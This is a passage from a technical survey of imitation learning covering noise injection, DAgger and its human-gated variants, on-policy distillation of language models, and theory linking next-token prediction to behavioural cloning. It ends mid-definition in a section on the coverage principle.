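Noisy runs can miss the states that the undisturbed expert visits. Suppose a car's position follows x′ = x + a and the expert always chooses a = −x, which returns the car to the centre line in one step. If every disturbance pushes the car half a metre left or right, then after the first step the noisy runs contain only the positions −0.5 and +0.5, while the undisturbed expert stays at 0. A clone that steers correctly at both recorded positions but drifts to the right at 0 fits the noisy data perfectly, although a single run without noise would reveal its error.

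Zhang and colleagues turn this example into a lower bound. The clone's mistake at the centre can't be arbitrarily large, because a smooth policy has to return to the correct action within about σ. If C_π limits how fast the policy's slope can change, the drift can still be of order C_π σ², and the squared error of order C_π² σ⁴. Doubling the noise can therefore quadruple the drift. When all disturbances have the same length, collecting more noisy runs doesn't remove this error. Varying the length helps little when actions have many components. For example, if z is uniform over a 17-dimensional ball, only one disturbance in 131,072 is less than half the maximum length.

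The density ratio also reflects this gap. In the car example, the expert's own C is infinite on the noisy runs because position 0 never appears in them. If half the runs in the record are clean, C is at most 2.

The penalty also limits how much noise a learner could use. With noisy runs alone, and under strong assumptions, the upper bound on the squared deviation is of order H × (e/σ² + σ²), where e is the clone's squared error on the recorded runs. The bound is smallest when σ² = √e. For e = 0.0001, the part in brackets is then 0.02, or 200 times e. Keeping clean runs in the data removes the second term, so the noise no longer has to shrink as the clone improves.

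### DART and ChauffeurNet

The technique is older than this theory. *DART* (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) fitted the noise to the learner's own errors, so that the expert would practise recovering from the mistakes the learner was likely to make. Each round had four steps:

1. Collect demonstrations with the current noise.
2. Train a clone on all the demonstrations so far.
3. Measure how the clone's actions differ from the expert's on the demonstrations, and average the products of these differences to get a covariance matrix.
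4. Scale the matrix to the error expected of the final clone, and use it as the covariance of the next round's noise.

For finite lists of actions, the equivalent is to replace the expert's action at random as often as the clone disagrees with it.

The supporting argument bounds the gap between the clone's error on the noisy expert's states and on its own states. If each step's error lies between 0 and 1, the gap is at most H√(KL/2), where KL is the divergence from the clone's episodes to the noisy expert's. Without noise, a deterministic expert makes this divergence infinite if the clone differs from it at all. Any amount of Gaussian noise makes the divergence finite, so the result is weak, but it gives a quantity to minimise.

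Laskey and colleagues tested the method on four simulated walking and running robots, and it performed as well as DAgger. On Humanoid, which has 17 action components, the noise reduced the expert's reward by only 5% during data collection. The policies that DAgger ran during training received over 80% less reward than the expert.

Four people then taught a real robot to push objects aside in a cupboard to clear a path to a mustard bottle. Each gave 10 clean demonstrations, followed by 30 more under each method. Clones trained on demonstrations without added noise succeeded in 49% of tests, compared with 79% when the noise was scaled to three times the measured error. At six times the measured error, they succeeded in 72%. The larger noise may have begun to disturb the demonstrators, although the gap is small for the number of tests.

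Unshaped noise did badly in the simulated tasks, and Laskey and colleagues took this as a reason to optimise the noise. But their unshaped noise was also very large, with a variance, summed over the action components, of 3 to 17 depending on the robot. In another test, noise with a randomly chosen shape matched DART when the summed variance was 0.5. Size therefore seems to have mattered more than shape, although the right size is hard to know before training.

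In the same period, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) at Waymo perturbed recorded driving, so nobody had to drive under noise. *ChauffeurNet* used about 60 days of human driving, drawn as top-down maps of the road and the vehicles on it. The researchers shifted the car's position at the midpoint of a recorded path by up to half a metre in each direction and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path through the new position back to the original route and used it as the training target. This extends Pomerleau's shifted camera images from one steering command to a whole path. Perturbed examples had a tenth of the weight of real ones, so that the network wouldn't learn to swerve.

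The researchers tested recovery by starting the car off-centre before a bend, in 20 variations. The plain clone never recovered. Adding only perturbed data let the car recover in half of them, those with lower starting speeds. Two versions that also penalised collisions and leaving the road, and put less weight on imitation, recovered every time. When the car had to pass a parked vehicle, the version with only perturbed data still hit it in about half the trials. The best version hit it in 10%, but had a larger error than the plain clone on recorded human driving.

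When a disturbance pushes a car away from the lane centre, it is easy to draw a path back on a map. In most robot tasks, though, no simple rule gives the correct action after a disturbance, so noise injection relies on the expert to supply it.

### Where the noise sends the system

Zhang and colleagues show that a learner needs far fewer examples than one for every possible deviation, because a clone's mistakes enter the system through its actions, the same way the noise does.

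For small deviations, the system is approximately linear. Let A_t and B_t describe how the next state responds to small changes in the state and the action at step t, and let K_t describe how the expert's action responds to the state. A deviation δ_t from the expert's path then evolves as

δ_{t+1} ≈ (A_t + B_t K_t) δ_t + B_t w_t,

where w_t is the disturbance to the action. The first term is what remains of earlier deviations after the expert's correction, and the second is the new push. If the disturbances are independent, with variance σ² in each component, the covariance of δ_t is approximately σ²W_t. The matrix W_t starts at zero and follows

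W_{t+1} = (A_t + B_t K_t) W_t (A_t + B_t K_t)ᵀ + B_t B_tᵀ.

This is the controllability Gramian of the system under the expert's control. Disturbances to the actions move the state furthest along its eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

In World 1, the expert removes a deviation in y within one step, so the variance of y is σ². A deviation in z shrinks to 0.6 of its size each step, so older disturbances add to newer ones and the variance of z approaches 1.56σ². If the actions moved a third coordinate only a hundredth as far, noise would barely change it, and the demonstrations would contain little information about how the expert responds to it. But the clone's action errors would also move it only a hundredth as far, so the learner would need less information about it.

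The proof then has to rule out a feedback loop in which small errors lead to larger ones. Suppose the clone's action is within ε(1 − ρ)/b of the expert's at every point up to a distance ε from the expert's path, where b and ρ are the system's stability constants when the expert controls it. While the clone stays within that distance, its action errors are too small to push it beyond ε, so it never leaves. The clone needs this accuracy only in directions in which action errors can push it, plus a small margin of order ε² for the curvature of the dynamics.

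Matching the expert near its path requires the right action on the path and the right response to small departures from it. Clean runs supply the first and noisy runs the second. When half the runs are clean, the main theorem says that

total squared deviation ≤ constant × H × e/σ²,

where e is now the clone's squared error on the mixture. The noise can be as large as the smoothness of the expert and the dynamics allows. The growth with the horizon is linear, even in systems that are unstable without feedback. The theorem requires a smooth clone and an expert that stabilises the system. It doesn't require persistent excitation, because directions that the actions can't reach may stay unexplored.

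A finer version of the bound has two terms. The first is proportional to the clone's error on clean runs and does not depend on H. The second measures how often the clone's squared error on the mixture exceeds a threshold proportional to σ². Once errors that large are rare, more noisy runs should help little.

### Tests against DAgger and DART

Zhang and colleagues cloned trained policies for HalfCheetah and Humanoid using 300-step episodes, half of them without added noise. DAgger and DART used the same number of episodes, split into five rounds. On HalfCheetah, adding large enough noise did much better than plain cloning and matched both iterative methods. On Humanoid, simple noise was more reliable than either. They attribute this to the poor early policies that DAgger has to run, and to DART shaping its noise too aggressively. They trained five clones per setting, but their Humanoid plot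 omits error bars, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

More noise helped within the tested range. On HalfCheetah, the share of clean runs made little difference once the data contained enough noisy runs, as the finer bound predicts. The drift penalty is a worst-case figure, and it seems to have been small in this task.

Noise can also be combined with action chunking. On the tool-hang task, where chunking had already helped, adding a little noise to half the demonstrations raised success further. Long chunks reduce this benefit because the clone must predict a chunk's later actions before the disturbances they correct have occurred, which makes those corrections unpredictable.

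### Perturbed experts for world models

Noise also makes a dynamics model less likely to ignore the action. To train that model, the log must include the noisy action that was executed, because it caused the next state.

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek et al., 2026) uses both kinds of label. It trains a world model in simulation, then adapts it to a real robot with 15 to 30 minutes of real data. The model compresses camera images or terrain maps into a short code, predicts how the code will change under a sequence of actions, and estimates the rewards. A planner uses these predictions to compare possible actions. Levy and colleagues expect the planner to exploit the model's errors where coverage is weak, so they deliberately collect data that includes mistakes.

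Half of the simulated episodes use weaker policies saved during the expert's training. In all episodes, noise comes in bursts. For the robot arm, a burst lasts 1 to 5 steps and is followed by 5 to 10 steps without noise, which gives the policy time to recover. Every step trains the dynamics model, but only undisturbed expert actions train the policy that suggests plans. These actions make up about 36% of the arm's data and include the expert's recoveries after each burst.

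To test whether this variety helps, the researchers trained models on different datasets and measured their performance in simulation, using success rate for the arm and average reward for the four-legged robot.

| Training data | Peg insertion | Table leg | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 0.90 | 0.85 | 22.78 |
| Half of the mixture | 0.72 | 0.61 | 22.73 |
| A tenth of the mixture | 0.06 | 0.02 | 19.38 |
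| Expert only, full amount | 0.10 | 0.05 | 16.68 |

On the arm, training on the full amount of expert data worked about as well as training on little more than a tenth of the mixture, and on the four-legged robot it matched an even smaller share. Variety again matters separately from quantity, but the test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from noise, because the mixture also includes data from weaker policies.

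Perturbed runs still need to be labeled with their actual outcomes. Xu and colleagues altered successful robot demonstrations, and 580 of the altered runs still succeeded. A model trained with every altered run labeled as a failure appeared less over-optimistic on the training failures, but it also lowered its predictions for actions that work.

### How far noise can reach

The noise must be large enough to show how the expert responds and small enough for the expert to handle. For Humanoid, Zhang and colleagues set the upper limit at the point where falls had cut the recorded steps to 80% of the maximum. A human demonstrator may also behave differently when the controls feel unreliable, though the theory behind DART assumes they won't.

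On real machines, noise injection avoids handing control to a half-trained policy. *Adaptor* (2026), a study of assisted remote control, cites this as its advantage over online correction, which burdens the supervisor and can put hardware in hazardous states. However, Zhang and colleagues warn that equal noise in every direction may not suit highly dexterous robots. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) applies the disturbances in simulation. It estimates the policy's typical errors around recorded expert data, samples states with similar errors, and computes actions that lead back to the expert's path. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) learns the joint distribution of observations and actions in the demonstrations and generates new pairs from it. Both methods avoid further demonstrations, but the accuracy of their labels depends on the rule or model that produces them.

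Adding noise to the expert's actions produces examples of recovery only where the expert can recover. In the version of the road where the car stays on the verge once it leaves, a 5% chance of a wrong turn at each step would put the car there in 99.4% of 100-step runs, and the driver could not steer back. Those runs would still be useful for training a dynamics model or an offline reinforcement learner, because they show that leaving the road is permanent.

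The expert's skill also limits how far the noise can take the system. A stabilising expert keeps the disturbed runs near the undisturbed path, so the data is enough for a clone that stays close to the expert, but not for one that starts somewhere else or is pushed hard. The same limit applies to discrete actions. If noise replaces 5% of an expert's choices with wrong ones, a state that takes five consecutive wrong choices to reach turns up about once in 3.2 million attempts. Getting examples of such states requires weaker policies in the data, different starting states, or an expert who labels the states the learner reaches by itself.

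## Expert correction on the learner's own states

Noise injection shows how the expert recovers from random disturbances, but these may not resemble the learner's own mistakes. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, gets its states from the learner instead. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011 as a loop:

1. Train a policy on expert demonstrations.
2. Run the policy and record the states it visits.
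3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

After the last round, the learner keeps whichever policy did best in validation.

The earlier clone steers wrongly on 1% of road steps and then stays on the verge, although it could return. It leaves the road in 63% of 100-step episodes, so a few runs are enough to add the verge to the dataset, labelled with the correct action. Once the clone has learned to return, its average loss falls from 36.6 steps to 0.98, even if it still steers wrongly just as often on the road.

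### Why the bound has one factor of H

The recoverability bound limits a clone's loss to u × H × e_clone, where u is the most that one mistake can add to the loss if the expert then takes over, and e_clone is the clone's error rate in the states it visits. DAgger collects the labels needed to reduce e_clone. But retraining changes the policy and therefore the states it visits, so the newest policy has always been trained on labels from earlier policies' states.

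Ross and colleagues handle this with online learning, where a learner repeatedly commits to a choice before finding out how it will be scored. In round i the learner commits to a policy π_i. The score ℓ_i(π) is then the rate at which any policy π would disagree with the expert in the states that π_i visited. A no-regret procedure guarantees that

(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) ≤ min_π (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π) + γ_N,

where γ_N, the average regret, goes to zero as the number of rounds N grows. Retraining on all the data has this property if the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least some fixed amount everywhere.

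Each ℓ_i(π_i) on the left is a policy's error rate in its own states. At least one policy does no worse than the average, so its e_clone is at most ε_N + γ_N, where ε_N is the minimum on the right. Therefore

loss ≤ u × H × (ε_N + γ_N).

With roughly uH rounds, the regret adds only a constant to the loss. The older cloning bound has a second factor of H because it converts an error rate in the expert's states into a loss in the clone's states, and DAgger doesn't need that conversion. If u is 1, H is 100 and the relevant error rate is 1%, the bound is 1 for DAgger and 100 for cloning. In the version of the road where the car can never leave the verge, u is 99 and DAgger's advantage disappears.

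The two error rates are different quantities, however. To make ε_N small, a single policy must match the expert in the states visited by every policy in the sequence. If no policy in the class can do this, more rounds won't help.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game with a floating track that the kart could fall off, using a linear controller that steered from a 25-by-19-pixel image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. More laps by the human expert did not reduce the clone's falls, because the laps were nearly identical. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the clone often got stuck against obstacles. DAgger's policies also got stuck there at first, but they learned from the expert's labels how to get free.

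### Labelling, taking over and backing up

The Mario expert was a planning program, which can label any state, but people find this harder. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) points out that drivers rely on feeling the car respond to them. If the learner is driving, the person's steering has no effect, so their labels may be poor. DAgger can execute the expert's action on a random share of steps, but switching control back and forth makes the car seem to respond late, and people may overcorrect.

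In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the person watches the policy drive, takes over when it gets into trouble, steers back to safety and returns control. Only the actions during takeovers enter the dataset. Kelly and colleagues compared the methods on a task where a car weaves between parked vehicles. Each method started from a clone trained on 10,000 labels and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger reduced collisions and road departures faster and more steadily than DAgger, which became unstable in later rounds as the learner got more control. The researchers suspect the apparent lag was spoiling the labels by then.

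Takeovers give better labels, but the no-regret bound doesn't carry over directly because the dataset leaves out every state where the person was content to watch. The person must also notice trouble in time. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), which studies robot hands, makes this easier by starting each correction from a saved state shortly before the failure.

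A takeover can also jolt a robot that is pressing against something. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) lets the person push on a handle attached to the arm while the policy keeps running. A small second network learns to add these pushes to the policy's actions. With 50 correction episodes, success rose from 40% to 100% at standing books on a shelf and from 20% to 70% at fitting a belt around two pulleys, over 20 trials per task. The same network trained on takeovers scored 45 and 30 points lower. Part of the gain came from a force sensor that the original policy lacked, since the best method without force data scored 45 and 20 points lower.

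A third approach is to demonstrate how to back up. In *RaC*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ask the operator to return the robot to a familiar state and then complete the current step. The episode ends there, so the dataset doesn't fill up with later steps reached through a mixture of human and robot behaviour. Although backing up undoes progress, it is often easier to learn than the step itself, because the robot can return to any of many earlier states, while only a few states count as success. It also lets the policy try again. If each attempt succeeds 60% of the time and the robot can always back up, at least one of three attempts succeeds 94% of the time.

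Ordinary demonstrations contain little recovery behaviour. Hu and colleagues found it in only 3.68% of episodes in DROID, a large robot dataset. On three real two-armed tasks and a simulated one, their method outperformed the previous best with a tenth of the data. *Recova* (2026) reports that DAgger raised a robot's mean success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%, and that adding recovery skills raised it to 87.5%.

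### Corrections or more demonstrations

Corrections also add data, so a fair test has to compare them with an equal number of extra demonstrations. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on eight tasks. Starting from the same demonstrations, the team added either 100 more demonstrations or 100 episodes in which a person could take over, collected in four rounds of 25. The results below are success rates in percent, with 25 trials per condition for the real robots.

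| Task | Before | 100 demonstrations | 100 corrected episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking and placing strawberries (simulated) | 53.2 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Taking a radio from a fridge (simulated) | 39.6 | 30.4 | 90.0 |
| Peg insertion | 28 | 48 | 92 |
| Preparing breakfast bowls | 4 | 76 | 96 |
| Packing books | 12 | 52 | 92 |
| Average of all eight tasks | 25.6 | 58.3 | 93.9 |

The person's time in control per episode fell by 72% between the first round and the last. Ai and colleagues did not count the time spent watching, so the two kinds of data may have taken different amounts of the person's time to collect.

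Training sets with the same number of episodes can also differ in their number of labels. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) controls for the number of labels. With 26,373 labels, a policy succeeded in 66.7% of 511 test scenes when all the labels came from the teacher's states, and in 87.8% when the training set included states the learner had visited. Increasing the teacher-only data to 111,555 labels raised success to only 78.8%. This is strong evidence that which states are labeled matters separately from how many labels there are.

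The no-regret proof needs many rounds of DAgger, but these robots got most of their gains from the first. In the same study, the first round added 20.4 points and the next two added about 2 points each, which is within the margin of error. Ai and colleagues also collected all 100 corrected episodes from the original policy in the simulated tasks. This gave 89.2% on strawberries and 80.0% on the fridge task, so most of the improvement did not depend on updating the policy between rounds. In the book task of Xu, Hou and colleagues, frequent updates made training unstable, and the final policy always failed.

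Weak starting policies can make early rounds less useful. Ross and colleagues' first Mario policies produced many examples of Mario stuck in the same place. Letting the expert act on half the steps in the second round, and halving that share in each later round, increased the average distance only slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030. Kelly and colleagues start from a clone because an untrained policy visits states that no competent driver would reach.

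Xu, Hou and colleagues recommend waiting until the original policy succeeds 10 to 20% of the time. But the breakfast policy started at 4%, so this is not a general threshold. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), average progress on folding a box and hanging up a jacket rose from 6.8% to 50.7% after one round of corrections and 79.8% after two. Each round got the robot further into the task, so the next corrections could address later failures.

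The studies conflict on whether to keep the learner's own actions as training examples. In *Pixel-UMI*, keeping the whole corrected episode gave 79.8%, compared with 69.8% for the human segments alone. On the strawberry task, training on everything reduced success to 10.8%, probably because the policy learned to repeat its own bad actions. DAgger avoids this problem because the expert labels every state.

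### A teacher that scores the student's text

The same mismatch occurs in language models, where it is called exposure bias. A small student model trained on a larger teacher's text must later continue its own text, which may contain mistakes the teacher would not make. On-policy distillation trains the student on its own text. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the teacher is the expert.

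At each training step, the student writes a response and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the token at every position. *OPRD* (2026) gives the usual loss as

Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) × ln[p_t(v) / q_t(v)],

where p_t(v) and q_t(v) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token v at position t. The inner sum is called the reverse KL divergence because it averages over the student's choices instead of the teacher's.

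Suppose the teacher gives token A a probability of 0.5, B 0.499 and C 0.001. A student that always writes A has a loss of 0.69, although it never writes B. A student that writes A half the time and C half the time has a loss of 3.11. The loss therefore mainly penalises writing text the teacher would be unlikely to write, and only weakly penalises leaving out text the teacher might write. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls this mode-seeking behaviour.

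The teacher is easier to consult than a human driver, and it supplies a distribution over actions instead of a single action. But the method usually trains on fresh text at each step without keeping the old examples, so the no-regret argument for retraining on all the data collected so far does not apply directly.

Ross and colleagues had already tried DAgger on handwritten text in 2011, using about 6,600 words. A classifier that read each letter separately got 82% of the characters right. Adding the correct previous letter as an input during training raised this to 83.6%, even though the classifier had to use its own guess in testing. Using DAgger to train it with its own guesses as inputs raised accuracy to 85.5%. The gain was modest, perhaps because a wrong guess changes only a small part of the next input and leaves the image of the next letter intact.

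*DistillLens* (2026) finds that on-policy methods give better results than training on fixed teacher text, but usually train more slowly. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) raises a more basic objection. After a poor start by the student, the teacher is also working from text unlike its own, so its probabilities may be a bad guide. The paper treats the teacher as giving nearly equal probability to every next token in such cases, so copying it makes the student less decisive. A teacher that can spot and correct the student's mistake would not have this problem, so the value of the labels depends on that ability.

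### Does interaction save data?

Despite these results, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that interaction has no general advantage over cloning with log loss when the policy class contains the expert's policy. For a deterministic expert and n episodes, the limits on the loss are of the order

- R × ln|Π| / n for cloning,
- u × H × ln|Π| / n for DAgger,

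where R is the largest total reward and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. R is at most H when each step's reward is at most 1, so DAgger's limit is no better unless u is below 1. The older comparison favoured DAgger because it used a looser bound for cloning.

A better analysis of DAgger can't change this in general. Foster and colleagues prove that for any n and H there is a problem in which every method, interactive or not, loses reward of order at least H/n, even though u is 1 and there are only two candidate policies. For example, suppose it snows on one day in 1,000, and only one of two gears is right in snow. The wrong gear loses one unit of reward per step, but the driver can change gear at any time. After 1,000 days there is a 37% chance that it has never snowed, in which case the learner can only guess which gear to use in snow. Asking the expert about the learner's own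 states doesn't help, because those states contain no snow either.

Policies that use a separate rule at each time step are an exception. For them, u can replace R in DAgger's bound, which makes the bound much smaller when mistakes are easy to correct. But most practical policies use the same network at every step.

Li and Zhang (2024) reply in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* that the comparison should count labelled states instead of episodes. Their version of DAgger runs the policy for a whole episode and asks the expert about one randomly chosen state. With m labels, its loss is at most of the order u × H × ln|Π| / m, compared with R × H × ln|Π| / m for cloning. If u is 1 and R is 100, it needs a hundredth as many labels for the same guarantee. The advantage remains as long as an interactive label costs less than R/u times as much as a demonstration label.

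In the snow example, 1,000 labels cover ten demonstrations of 100 steps, which have a 1% chance of including a snowy day. If the expert instead labels one step on each of 1,000 days, the chance rises to 63%. This is more efficient if the expert's time is the main constraint, but the learner has to drive on 100 times as many days, which the label count doesn't include. Li and Zhang's method matched or beat cloning on several of four simulated movement tasks with 1,000-step episodes, using half as many labels. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks.

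### Where the practical gains could come from

Foster and colleagues expect interaction to help in practice, and suggest several reasons that their main theorem leaves out. One is misspecification, as in the traffic-light example, where neither rule matches the expert. Cloning picked the rule that repeats the previous action over the one that responds to the light. If the copying rule controls the car for one drive, the car runs through 50 red steps, and the expert labels each one "brake". In an equal mixture of old and new data, the copying rule's error rate rises from 1% to 25.5%, while the other rule's stays at 3%, so retraining picks the rule that responds to the light.

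This may explain why the evidence on the two sides differs so much. In their games, Ross and colleagues used linear controllers, which probably could not represent the expert's policy. Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same network architecture as the expert to make sure it could. Robot policies trained on human demonstrations are likely closer to the first case, since a person may use information the cameras don't capture. Robot actions are also continuous, which makes the linear bound for cloning of little use.

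Another possible reason is that recovering from a mistake is easier to learn than the behaviour itself. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step problem where the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a simple second action can correct any mistake. A cloning method that must choose a policy from the class has to learn the pattern, which can take arbitrarily many episodes. DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the correction from a few episodes. They admit that the example is contrived, but it resembles the argument for teaching robots to back up.

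Exploration could also help if the learner deliberately visited states that reveal what the expert would do elsewhere. Foster and colleagues give an example where visiting one such state is enough to identify the expert's whole policy. Neither the expert nor DAgger ever visits that state, so the example is a reason to design better interactive methods but can't explain DAgger's success.

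## What the theory says about next-token prediction

A model trained on game records or driving routes is a behavioural cloner. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) define this correspondence exactly in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. The state is the prefix (the prompt and all the tokens so far). The action is the next token, and the transition appends it to the prefix. The expert is whatever process produced the record, H is the number of tokens, and the usual training loss is the log loss of behavioural cloning.

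The model doesn't have to learn how adding a token changes the prefix, but the prefix is different from the state of the world it describes, such as the board position in a chess record. When an agent browses the web, its next prefix contains the page that its action opened as well as the tokens it wrote. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) applies the older bound for behavioral cloning, which grows quadratically with the number of steps, to such agents.

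### Almost every long prefix is new

Two different prefixes never merge, because generation only adds tokens. The states therefore form a tree, like the one Chen and Jiang used to show that in some environments no dataset can cover every policy.

Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, found that only 17.2% of prefixes from held-out chess games also occur in the 9.95 million training games. Most of these must be openings, since a prefix can occur in the training games only if all its shorter prefixes do. In games of random legal moves, the figure is 1.2%. Similarly, *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found that 93% of the ten-token sequences written by Pythia, an open language model, do not occur in its training data.

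Density ratios over prefixes are therefore mostly infinite when computed from the recorded data. Ratios between the underlying distributions are little better, because they can grow exponentially with the length of the prefix. Zhang and Jiang (2024) point out in *On the Curses of Future and History in Future-dependent Value Functions* that the ratio for a history is the product of the ratios between the two policies' action probabilities at every step. Ratios of state occupancies avoid this growth because many histories can end in the same state, whereas different prefixes are always different states.

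Suppose a walker circles a block with four corners, and the record lists only the moves, clockwise or anticlockwise. The recorded walker picks a direction at each corner by tossing a fair coin, while the policy we want to use goes clockwise 60% of the time. After 100 moves, the all-clockwise prefix is 1.2^100, or about 83 million, times as likely under the policy as in the record. But both walkers are then equally likely to be at either of the two corners reachable in 100 moves, so any combination of corner and next move is at most 1.2 times as likely under the policy as in the record.

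### Which prefixes belong together

Coverage therefore helps a sequence model only if the model responds the same way to different prefixes that lead to the same position. A world representation produces this behavior by reducing each prefix to the position and anything else that affects the next token, such as a route's destination or a player's strength.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turn this into a test of behaviour. They consider worlds with finitely many states, where fixed rules determine which tokens each state allows. Two prefixes that lead to the same state must allow the same continuations, and the compression metric tests whether the model treats them as doing so. Two prefixes that lead to different states must differ in at least one continuation, and the distinction metric tests whether the model captures the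 difference.

That continuation may be long. Vafa and colleagues describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 after every prefix has no information about the board, yet its next move is certain to be legal in more than 99% of states, so it passes a test that checks only single moves.

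Merging too many states also worsens coverage. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues, 2024) studies how much data it takes to estimate a policy's return. If every function the learner can fit has the same values in two states, the learner has to treat them as one. The amount of data needed then depends on the coverage coefficient for the merged states, which can grow exponentially with the horizon H even if the ordinary C grows only as H³. The theorem concerns value functions, so it applies to next-token prediction only by analogy.

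The training loss doesn't specify which prefixes are interchangeable, so the model has to infer this from the training data. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) isolates this kind of learning. The networks were trained to predict a fourth token from three. One random table mapped the first two tokens to a hidden value, and another mapped that value and the third token to the fourth. Two opening pairs with the same hidden value are interchangeable, but the network can learn this only from examples in which both pairs give the same output with the same third token.

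Chang and colleagues call an input covered if such swaps can turn it into a training example. Coverage in this sense is a property of the data, but it concerns substitutions rather than how often a policy visits a state. A test input needed only one shared context to count as covered, but accuracy was higher with more shared contexts and stayed at chance for uncovered inputs. Inside the network, pairs with the same hidden value formed clusters, which were tighter where the evidence was stronger. When one token affected the output in two ways, the network formed separate representations of the hidden value for different contexts instead of a single one.

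A chess model must generalise between positions as well as recognise repeated ones, because only 22.5% of Walker and Lyons's held-out positions occur in the training games, barely more than the share of prefixes that do. For instance, it must learn that a bishop moves in the same way wherever the pawns are. Networks can learn to generalise in this way when trained to output the full state of the game after every move. Walker and Lyons's networks reached about 99.9% accuracy on unseen prefixes, but they were trained with labels that show directly which prefixes lead to the same position, information that a record of moves does not directly provide.

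### Three predictions

For a model trained on skilled play, the theory suggests that:

- errors will be most common in positions that the record rarely contains;
- forcing the model through unusual moves will make it fail, even if its ordinary play is sound;
- adding mistakes and recoveries to the record will make the model's representation of the world more reliable.

These are inferences from results about policies and dynamics models, not theorems about what a network represents.

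The first follows from how the training loss weights errors. If a kind of position makes up 0.1% of the record, a model with an average error rate of 0.1% could be wrong on every position of that kind. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) gives some indirect support. A chess network rated 2,054 in ordinary games was rated only 1,539 when the pieces on the back rank started in a shuffled order. That network receives the board itself as input, so it had trouble choosing moves rather than tracking the position.

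The second prediction follows because a model that chooses its own moves tends to stay near the record. If players choose a certain move 5% of the time, forcing it makes the resulting prefix 20 times as common as in the record, and forcing three such moves makes it 8,000 times as common. An unusual order of moves can still lead to a common position, and a model that correctly groups prefixes leading to the same position should handle it. The harm should therefore come from rare positions rather than surprising moves.

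*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested something close to this by having adversaries try to lead chess models into making illegal moves. Models trained on a large set of human games seemed surprisingly robust, but the attacks succeeded significantly more often after openings of 10, 20 or 30 random legal moves per player. The paper suggests that the models had seemed robust because they kept returning to familiar kinds of games. Random openings produce both unusual moves and rare positions, so the experiment can't show which of these made the attacks more successful.

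The third prediction needs more care, because a game record contains the move the player made, whereas the log in noise injection contains the action the expert intended. A model trained on a player's mistakes therefore also learns to make them, so its play could get worse. Its representation of the board should still improve, because a blunder changes the position by the same rules as a good move. One way to improve the representation without teaching the model to make mistakes would be to keep them in the prefix but leave them out of the loss.

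*PA1-OPD* (2026) does something similar when training language models. It extends prefixes from the training text by one token sampled from the student, then trains the student on a teacher's probabilities for the next token. Extending a prefix by a second sampled token gave almost exactly the same average loss as sampling two separate one-token extensions.

### When the model cannot fit the record

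If the model class contains the process that wrote the record, the horizon-free guarantee for cloning with log loss also applies to next-token prediction. It covers sequences that the model itself writes from the same kinds of prompts as in the record. It does not cover prefixes that someone else forces on the model, so a model can satisfy the guarantee and still fail in all the ways predicted above.

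Rohatgi and colleagues study what happens when the model class doesn't contain the process that generated the text, perhaps because the network is too small to represent all the text on the internet. They measure the squared Hellinger distance between the trained model's sequences and the record's, and compare it with the distance for the best model in the class. With log loss, the ratio of the first distance to the second can grow in proportion to the sequence length H, however much data there is. Ignoring constants, if the best model in the class has an error of 0.0001, the trained model could have an error of 0.1 on sequences of 1,000 tokens.

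Changing the loss for individual tokens does not solve the problem in general. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that builds the model one position at a time can have an error larger than the best model's by a factor of order H, even when given the true distribution exactly. They call this the next-token prediction barrier. But in their construction, the best model's error is only 2^−H. When H is 100 tokens, a hundred times that error is still far too small to notice, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but does not show that the harm is large in practice.

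*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* proves that the factor does not grow when KL divergence is the error measure. The horizon then affects only the part of the error that more data can reduce. But the best model by KL divergence may be a poor imitator. In Jiang and colleagues' example of 100 yes-or-no choices, log loss selects θ = 1, which has a KL divergence of 0.44, over θ = 0, which has 0.69. Yet θ = 0 is the better imitator. On a quality score between 0 and 1, it can lose at most 0.01, while θ = 1 can lose up to about 0.2.

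The example also limits the first prediction. Minimizing log loss made the model worse in common episodes to fit rare ones slightly better, so when a model can't fit the record, its errors need not be concentrated in rare positions.

A network that can't keep track of a chess board is misspecified in this sense. Walker and Lyons trained a transformer and recurrent networks, which update a stored summary after each move, on the same games. At about 3 and 8 million parameters, the recurrent networks strongly outperformed the transformer. At about 18 million, accuracy on human games was close to its ceiling, but the architectures still performed differently on random games of the same length at 43 million. A test on human games alone would have hidden this difference.

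### The coverage principle

Language-model researchers also use "coverage" for the probability that a model gives to good responses. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define the coverage profile as

Cov_N = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N,

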